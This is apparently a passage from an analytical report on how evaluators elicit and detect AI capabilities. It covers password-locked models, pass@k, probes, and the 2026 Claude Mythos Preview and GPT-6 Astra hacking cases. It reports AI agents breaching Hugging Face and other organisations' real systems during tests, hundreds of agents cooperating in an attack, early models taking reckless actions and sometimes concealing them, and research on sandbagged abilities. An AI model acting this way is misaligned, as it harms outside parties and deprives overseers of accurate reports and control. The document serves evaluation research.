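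They would then need to know which part forms first, and whether it has any other use. I expect this to be difficult, because following data through a program is also essential for writing and repairing code. An alarm tied to that skill would go off for every competent programming model, just as Howe's simple alarm went off in the second language. There may be no part of the network specific to finding flaws, only ordinary programming skill applied persistently to an unusual purpose, in which case there would be no distinctive precursor to find.

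Measuring false alarms would also be difficult, because it would take models that resemble the real one but cannot find flaws. Leaving writing about computer security out of the training text might not produce such models, since a model could learn a good deal from ordinary bug fixes. Frontier developers normally train one model of each kind, so they have no such comparisons. Howe thinks a library of deliberately blocked runs is the most useful thing these developers could take from the study. Small blocked runs would be affordable, but if small models can't find flaws anyway, an alarm that doesn't go off on them proves very little.

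Researchers would also have to measure the timing again. Copying appears early in pretraining, but a model may become good at finding flaws only in post-training, when reinforcement learning rewards it for reading code, running it and testing its guesses. A rule calibrated on pretraining might not apply then. Some of the ability may also depend on tools the user supplies, which measurements of the weights would not capture.

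Nanda and colleagues suggest the more modest approach of fully understanding a mechanism in small models and using it as a guide to parts of a larger one. Olsson and colleagues did this with induction heads. For software flaws, researchers might train many small models to recognise one kind of flaw in very short programs, and record which internal changes precede that ability. If the same changes came before the ability in successively larger models, a developer would have a reason to watch for them in the next one, though they might be a sign only of the ability to recognise that kind of flaw.

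Howe's combined alarm also needed a test that could detect slight progress, and an alarm for the ability to find software flaws would probably need one too. An evaluator might ask a model where the flaw is and measure the probability it assigns to the faulty line. The result would depend on whether the prompt brought out what the model could do.

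## Can a model have an ability that its tests do not show?

To test whether a model can find software flaws, an evaluator has to choose a prompt, and may also give the model tools, several attempts or further training. Any of these choices can change the score, so a model that can find flaws may still score low.

### The elicitation ladder

Evaluators have several ways to bring out an ability, which form a rough ladder from cheap to expensive:

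1. They ask the question plainly.
2. They improve the prompt, for example by adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step working.
3. They give the model tools and scaffolding, meaning software that runs the model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its commands.
4. They let it make many attempts and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds.
5. They fine-tune it on the task.

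Suppose a model misses a flaw when someone pastes in a file and asks what is wrong with it. This failure does not rule out that the model could find the flaw if the prompt told it to trace each input through the program, if it could run the program, if it had 200 attempts, or if it were first trained on fifty solved examples.

At the top of the ladder, an evaluator risks the opposite mistake, because enough fine-tuning would teach the model a new ability. A prompt can do this too. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give the example of translating French words. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies the ability. They count only abilities that a reasonable prompt can bring out, whereas the definition used here also includes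 those that light further training can bring out.

A report of what a model cannot do is therefore incomplete unless it describes the elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that without this information the claim is only about the configuration tested. It cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on some tasks much more than changing the model version.

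Developers know that tests can underestimate a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one safety policy in which the developer promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to avoid this. The paper gives the policy only 50 per cent on this point, because the developer had not shown that its efforts would match those of people who might misuse the model.

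### Two scores for one model on one day

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model received two official scores on the same test. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness (the software that connects the model to the games) and 99.9 per cent with another.

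With the Standard harness, the model keeps nothing between moves except the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

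| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The worst result with the Provider Adapter is far above the best with the Standard harness. Spending doesn't explain the gap, since the 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7 per cent run cost about $26,000. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize's description of the harnesses suggests that the cause is memory.

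The lower score cannot be the limit of what Astra can do, because the same model did better the same day. But the higher score measures the model together with software that manages its memory, so the lower score is the one to use for judging what the model can do with only its own notes. ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares companies' models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

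For a dangerous ability, I think the higher score would matter more, provided that users can get the same features. If a safety policy had set its threshold at 80 per cent on a test like this, Astra would have been above or below it depending on the harness, so such a policy needs to specify the harness as well as the score.

### What many attempts reveal

Developers have recently improved models' reasoning mostly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training teaches models new ways to reason. They gave models from before and after the training many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

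How a model ranks against others can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose one model has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, they score 2 and 60 per cent. With 256 attempts, the first solves about 99 per cent (1 − 0.98^256), while the second still solves 60 per cent.

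Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the score with 256 attempts fell.

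With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the working on the hardest problems that the original model had solved. On GSM8K, the model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, a competition for strong school students, it did so for five of the six problems that the researchers could judge clearly. The programming results agreed with the maths results, and passing by guesswork is nearly impossible there because each program must pass a series of tests. The researchers also checked whether the original models would have been likely to write the trained models' solutions, but they used only two problems, so this adds little evidence.

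Even with many attempts, the original models might have scored higher with a better prompt. Base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers unless the prompt contains examples, and Yue and colleagues left examples out to keep the comparison fair.

If the result holds generally, evaluators could let the base model try each task several hundred times before reinforcement learning begins. The tasks it solves even once are the ones that training could make reliable. Like PassUntil, which also counts rare successes, this test works only if a computer can check the answers. The need to check answers also limits the risk from the base model, since a user who can't tell which of 256 answers is right gains little from having them all. This limit is weaker for exploits, which an attacker can easily test, than for instructions for making a toxin, which a novice can't easily check.

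Other researchers have since found cases where reinforcement learning did more than make rare successes common. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of programming-like puzzles on which a 4-billion-parameter model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved the whole family. An evaluator who stopped at 128 attempts would have reported zero just before the score rose to 100 per cent, though the original model might have succeeded on the thousandth attempt.

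*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that both sides are right, but about different stages of training, because training can first narrow and later widen the range of problems a model can solve. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly holds that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of the model's competence. Evaluators should therefore be least reassured when a base model fails at tasks of this kind.

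Research on models' internals also supports both sides of this question. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that training a single vector, at any one of many layers, recovered a substantial part of the reasoning gain from full fine-tuning. Because the addition is so small, it probably uses mechanisms the model already had.

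*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of working and tries another. Adding a steering vector computed from a base model's activations made the reasoning-trained model backtrack more, but adding the same vector to the base model did not. The base model contained the representation but did not use it to backtrack, so someone who found the representation and announced the ability would have raised a false alarm.

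### Images that ordinary prompts did not produce

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed an ability that had formed but that ordinary prompts did not yet elicit. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. To draw one, a model has to treat size and colour as separate properties that it can recombine.

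With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. The researchers then tried two other methods on saved checkpoints. In one, they changed the model's activations by adding or subtracting the components for a property such as blue. In the other, they exaggerated the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than the one they wanted. Both methods began to work at about 6,000 steps in every run.

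At 6,000 steps, the models still lacked a good connection between the prompt and the ability. Park and colleagues showed this by taking the part of a finished network that processes the prompt and putting it into earlier checkpoints. The modified checkpoints responded to ordinary prompts from about the point in training when the other two methods started to work.

The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities. The training pictures included women, but none wearing hats, and after 2 million steps the model still did not draw a woman with a hat when asked. Changing its activations made it draw one. Throughout training, an evaluator using ordinary prompts would have recorded that the model lacked this ability, even after the model had acquired it.

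For the circles, these methods revealed the ability about 2,000 training steps before ordinary prompts did, a quarter of the training time that ordinary prompts needed. However, the researchers had to know which property to look for and what a correct picture would look like. Exaggerating the colour is also a kind of prompt, so a persistent evaluator might have found the ability on the ladder's second rung, without examining the network's internals. Park and colleagues worked mostly with artificial pictures and very simple properties. They hypothesise that other generative models also acquire abilities before ordinary prompts can elicit them.

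### Facts that a model can recognise but does not state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models roughly 1,700 questions with definite answers that are hard to guess, such as who someone's spouse is or which company makes a product. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from each model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and measured how well different methods separated right answers from wrong ones.

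Some methods used only what an outsider can observe, such as the probability that the model would write an answer or would call it true when asked. The other was a linear probe, which the researchers trained on separate questions to judge from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. They scored each method on every pair of one right and one wrong answer, by how often it ranked the right one higher.

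One question was which company produced the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma model gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model would write them put the right answer higher in three pairs, whereas the probe did so in all eight. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though it occasionally wrote "Volvo".

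Across the three models, the probe scored on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best score from outputs alone. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Meta's Llama, so models differ a lot in how much of their knowledge they express. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

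This is good evidence that the fourth rung of the ladder can miss what a model has learned. It is less clear that the model had an ability in any practical sense, because in those extreme cases the researchers had to supply the correct answer before the probe could pick it out. When the probe chose only among answers the model had written, it raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Adding the missing correct answers to the list would have raised accuracy to 32.0 per cent.

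Someone who didn't know the answers could use this knowledge by listing possible answers and running the probe on each. That would be easy for a question about bus manufacturers, but for a question about a spouse the list could include billions of people. Gekhman and colleagues also studied single facts, and recognising the right name among wrong ones is very different from carrying out a plan with many steps.

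### How well fine-tuning recovers a known ability

A model that recognises a test may perform differently than it would in use. And when an evaluator fails to elicit an ability, they usually can't tell whether the model lacks it or the method was too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues removed this uncertainty by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Since they knew how well the models performed with the password, they could measure how much of the ability each method recovered.

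The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability that was already there. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

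Fine-tuning on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and this often worked even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. This matters for dangerous abilities because an evaluator may have good examples for only a small, harmless part of the subject.

Several of the attempts fell short:

- On explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never reached the level that the password gave. The researchers think the model could not imitate those answers well.
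- Examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced results better than Llama 7B's own but often well below the hidden level. More examples did not close the gap.
- With no examples, only a way to mark answers, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming. It did badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated one so weak that it almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

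The second failure is the most worrying for frontier models. If a model becomes better than people at some task, nobody can write examples as good as its best work, and evaluators will have to use weaker ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had already tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. They think their result means such tests support weaker conclusions.

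A password is also an unusually simple reason for an ability to stay hidden. Locking these models trained them to give strong answers when the password was present, which may have made the ability easier to bring back. In a test with very small models on an artificial task, models trained with the lock from the start could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples as for models locked after their initial training.

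Later studies have mostly confirmed that researchers can recover such abilities, though the best method has varied between studies. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing models' activations worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On three models that another group had locked, the method recovered 99 and 94 per cent of the hidden performance in two versions of Mistral but only 44 per cent in Gemma.

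*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that the ranking of methods for eliciting an ability can reverse. It compared putting five worked examples in the prompt with fine-tuning all of a model's weights, using Mistral models in which the ability had been locked behind a password or suppressed by another technique, circuit-breaking.

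| Model | Accuracy with five examples in the prompt (%) | Accuracy after full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51.4 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28.1 | 29.4 |

The fine-tuning figures are averages of five runs, which varied widely for the first model. Even so, an evaluator who used only the most resource-intensive method would have missed much of what a better prompt revealed in both password-locked models, and one who used only the prompt would have missed about half of what fine-tuning revealed in the circuit-broken base model. The ladder ranks methods by the resources and effort they require, so the lower rungs are still worth trying when a higher one fails.

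It is uncertain how far these successes carry over to abilities that nobody hid on purpose. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if almost any method can unlock a model, success is better evidence of a weak lock than of a strong method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which examined ten Llama-based models, also got good results from training but warns that password-locked models may be easier cases than natural ones. I would treat these experiments as a minimum standard. Passing them does not make a method reliable, but a method that cannot recover an ability known to be present should not reassure anyone when it fails to find an unknown one.

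### Does an ability matter if nobody can elicit it?

One objection is that hidden abilities pose little immediate risk. If skilled evaluators cannot bring out an ability with better prompts, tools, thousands of attempts and fine-tuning, a criminal with less money and skill probably can't either. Gekhman and colleagues' extreme cases support this objection, since a fact that can be extracted from a model only by someone who already has the answer is hardly dangerous.

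The usual reply is that other people keep looking for abilities after the evaluators stop. Elicitation methods improve after a model's release, as they did when GPT-3's users discovered step-by-step prompting, and each improvement can apply to models already in use. The evaluators' failure to elicit an ability also shows only that their own methods did not work. Many users will try things that a small team did not think of, and some may have better examples for fine-tuning.

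*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's evaluation result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and recommends that developers publish it with the elicitation conditions. The next steps depend on how they release the model. If it runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can monitor how people use it, rerun old tests when a new elicitation method appears, and restrict access if the results change. This gives the developer some time to respond if the model has an ability that nobody can yet elicit.

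If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them or see what people do with them. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, and in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments a single example was often enough to bring out a hidden ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends elicitation testing before the weights are released, because the developer has no control afterwards. The objection is weakest here, since an elicitation method discovered a year later would work on every copy already downloaded.

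## How quickly do evaluators and red teams find a new ability?

An ability stays latent only until somebody tries the right prompt, tool or further training. Frontier developers employ people to try these before releasing each model to the public. If these testers usually find a dangerous ability within days, developers can manage without forecasts or internal signals. They can test each model once they have it and still recognise the ability before it does any harm.

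This view relies on evaluators having prepared for the most dangerous abilities in advance, so that they already know what to look for when a new model arrives. They have been preparing for years. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, a policy that defines levels of dangerous ability, in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for hacking skill since 2023 and has built harder tests as models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

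Two models from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, provide the best evidence for this view. Both were exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, and each developer knew this before the public could use its model.

### From training snapshots to public release

Evaluators get several chances to find an ability, the first during training, when developers run automated tests on snapshots (checkpoints) of the model. Anthropic ran its automated biology and chemistry tests on several snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, including a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score any of them reached. It also had an older model summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning and rate how surprising or worrying each one was. Researchers then read some of the transcripts.

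Expert red teams and trials with human participants take longer. To finish in time, Anthropic's biology and chemistry experts worked with an earlier snapshot of the model, and the company compared automated scores to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the final model. The most thorough tests were therefore run on a version that was later trained further.

Next, the developer's own staff start using the model for their daily work, which covers a wider range of tasks than any test, but their claims about it can be mistaken. In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic corrected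 the claims before it published its assessment.

Outside institutes usually get a snapshot of a model before its release. One institute gave Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. The model found four, which would probably have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found two. The testers had little time, so Mythos Preview could run only a few experiments and might have done better with longer access.

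Public users are the last to get access to the model. They are by far the largest group, but by then the developer can no longer keep the ability inside the company.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw signs of very strong general ability during training, and held the model back for a 24-hour review before making it available to staff on 24 February 2026. Members of its red team seem to have noticed the hacking ability almost at once. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who stress-tests models for Anthropic, tried the model one February evening and was staggered by what it could do, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Logan Graham, who leads the 15-person team, told Bloomberg that "within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different" (quoted in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*).

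Both men were speaking after Anthropic had decided to present the model as exceptional, and "different" does not identify an ability. The test results are better evidence. The model solved all 35 challenges in one of Anthropic's older hacking tests on every attempt, so the test was no longer informative and the company turned to real software. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this task into a formal test of 250 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did far better. It could use four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

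Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that what most worried Anthropic during internal testing was the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks, not just exploit them one at a time. This was enough to change the company's plans. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said that only selected organisations would get it, to help them secure important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

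AISI then reported that, in its own tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. The model was the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. But the model was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

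The model did not finish a second simulation, of an industrial system, but a newer checkpoint did about a month later. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI published its results for this checkpoint on 13 May. It finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic's partners had been using this version since 7 April. For five weeks, AISI's published simulation results therefore understated what the model in use could do.

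### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went public sooner, announcing on 7 August 2026 that evaluations of Astra "over the past few days" had shown large advances in coding and hacking. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. (This is weaker than finding that Astra has reached it, as the section on what happens when tests can no longer settle the question explains.) A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

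OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but continued testing. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. This result was hard to interpret because the training data might have contained the answers, so OpenAI's staff built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

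On 1 September, 25 days after the first notice, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The company began rolling it out on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). The August notice did well by the standard in the first section, because it identified the ability, the level and the model before release, and OpenAI's later tests confirmed it. However, OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran these tests and judged the result.

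| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Strong general ability during training, before 24 February 2026 | Not published |
| First reported test of the ability | February 2026, as internal review began | A few days before 7 August 2026 |
| Recognition by the developer | Within hours, as the red team's head remembers it | 6 August ("cannot rule out"); a firm finding by 1 September |
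| Public notice | 7 April 2026 | 7 August and 1 September 2026 |

The public learned about Claude Mythos Preview roughly six weeks after staff began using it, and about Astra the day after OpenAI reached its first conclusion.

### When the clock starts

"Within days" means within days of the first suitable test. The date either model acquired the ability is unknown. If Claude Mythos Preview could already write exploits a month before anyone on the red team tried it, recognising the ability took a month, even though the red team needed only hours to find it. Anthropic could narrow down the date by running the Firefox test on snapshots saved during training.

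There may be no single date on which a model gains an ability. Epoch AI reports that an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the version released to partners in April was much better. The ability was therefore still growing after Anthropic first had a version to test, and the red team may have been impressed in February by a considerably weaker version than the one the company announced.

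OpenAI's account leaves a similar gap. It attributed its conclusion to its "latest" evaluations, which suggests it had run earlier ones, but it did not describe them. It had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after a security incident in July, so the model existed in some form well before the few days mentioned in the notice. The ability may have formed in the last weeks of training, in which case OpenAI found it very quickly, or it may have been present since June.

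This uncertainty makes little difference to the risk of misuse. Nobody outside the company could use either model in the meantime, so an ability that went unnoticed for a month could not have helped a criminal. The uncertainty matters more if a model under test can affect anything outside the laboratory, and events in the summer of 2026 suggest that this may be possible.

### How large the step was

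Recognising the change quickly matters little if the model was only slightly better than the one before. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, though Anthropic's announcement had mentioned them together.

The step in exploiting flaws was large. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results for the early checkpoint and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests.

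The evidence is mixed on whether Claude Mythos Preview is better than older models at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to 100 million dollars in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies mostly in judging which flaws are serious and making fewer false reports.

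So the red team was right about the ability that had worried it most, but Anthropic's broader claim about finding flaws is harder to confirm. Extending the index's trend line would have predicted this level of skill in about November 2026, seven months after partners received the model. AISI's own estimates were also too slow. In November 2025 it estimated that hacking ability (measured by the length of task a model can complete) was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In this case testing was more accurate than extrapolation, though it could begin only once the model existed.

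### Did Anthropic train the model to hack?

Anthropic's red team says that it did not set out to teach Claude Mythos Preview to hack. If Anthropic had trained the model to do this, the case would be less impressive, because its staff would have seen the success rate rise during training. In a post quoted in harshitrathod.pages.dev's *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), the team calls the ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, reporting that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. The red team's statement does not rule out such training, since a developer could train a model to find and fix bugs without intending to teach it to exploit them.

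Some people without inside information suspect that Anthropic did train the model on attacks. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because there is plenty of public software to practise on and a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had the necessary test environments from its coding work and safety evaluations. They also argue that a sudden jump in one skill usually means the developer worked on it, and this model improved much more in hacking and programming than in most other areas.

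Another, simpler explanation for part of the jump, which thezvi notes in *Claude Mythos #3*, is that the model is larger than its predecessors, so it should benefit from its size as well as from a year's progress in methods. This fits Anthropic's measurements of general ability. Anthropic combined scores from hundreds of tests into an index and found that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the period. The model's programming and reasoning had therefore improved too, as the red team's explanation requires. A broad improvement does not explain why hacking improved so much more than other skills, though success at a long attack can rise steeply when each step becomes a little more reliable.

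Anthropic's account deserves more weight than the outsiders' because its staff know what they trained the model on, while the outsiders are reasoning from a pattern of scores. Nobody outside the company can confirm its account without seeing the list of training tasks. If Anthropic is right, a red team quickly recognised a dangerous ability that training had not aimed at, which, on the sceptical argument, should rarely happen. If the outsiders are right, the case shows only that a company can notice the results of its own work. Either way, Anthropic had tests for hacking because it had listed hacking as a concern for years.

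### What evaluators noticed late

During the 24-hour review, Anthropic ran about a dozen kinds of checks in parallel. For example, it replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The reviewers found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing aims of its own, and recommended letting staff use it. Over the following weeks, early versions sometimes took reckless actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to conceal them. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, and acknowledges that the review missed the most worrying behaviour.

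The company gives several reasons. The worst behaviour was rare and occurred in very long working sessions, which its automated tester could not imitate well. Because only a small group could use the model, fewer people tried fewer kinds of task. With only a day available, the reviewers concentrated on the most blatant failures. The review's main purpose was to find out how the model would behave, so what it missed was an action rather than an ability.

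In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue from this case that testing before deployment cannot be the main means of control. They want developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use, and periodically renew permission to run them. Their argument is convincing for rare spontaneous misbehaviour, which evaluators can't produce on request and which may not appear until a model has done a great deal of work. It is weaker for abilities, because evaluators can ask a model to demonstrate them.

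The most serious late discovery came in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in which they had to develop exploits. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

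This was also mainly a failure to notice an action rather than an ability, since OpenAI already rated its models High for hacking and the agents were in the middle of a hacking test. The scale of their cooperation is harder to classify. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and an evaluator who tested one agent at a time could not have discovered that hundreds could work together.

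Afterwards, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into a new one, adding decoy systems that a model might attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. A test can easily catch a model that misbehaves in more than half of its runs, but OpenAI wrote this one only after the real incident.

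On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that a review of its hacking evaluation transcripts had found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and got into an outside organisation's real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April. Again, the company knew what its models could do but had not noticed the breaches, although the evidence may have been in its transcripts for three months.

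These incidents weaken the case for relying on tests more than the word "action" suggests. That case depends on the developer seeing a dangerous ability in the laboratory before it affects anyone outside, but here the tests themselves led to harm outside. A developer that tests a model for a dangerous ability therefore has to contain the model as though it already had that ability.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model's abilities. In a summary, Anthropic says it found oversights late in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, but it doesn't say by how much. A small example comes from the Firefox test, where an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored higher after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had been spending its effort on those two flaws, which it could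 recognise as promising but could not exploit. An evaluator who ran only the original test would have underestimated Sonnet.

### What users find after release

The clearest case with known dates is step-by-step prompting, which GPT-3's users discovered about two months after the model's paper appeared. Developers now test far more thoroughly before release, so the delay for an equally useful technique might be shorter, or evaluators might find it before users do.

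More recently, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published examples of software flaws the model had found. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE then claimed that even some small open models, already public at the time of the announcement, could recognise several of these flaws. If so, part of the ability that caused alarm in April 2026 had already been freely available, and people looked for it in older models only because a newer one had drawn attention to it. However, the claim comes from the company itself, and recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided in a large program.

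Partner organisations learned more about the model after they received it in April. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security services, reported that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Anthropic's red team had already noticed this ability in its own tests, but the partners found that it could also help them defend their systems by showing which minor flaws to fix first. The maintainers of curl found a limit to the model's abilities.

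### Searching for abilities that nobody has named

Most of these tests began with a list of abilities to look for. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) tried to do without a list by having a model invent the tests. One model, the "scientist", proposes tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the first.

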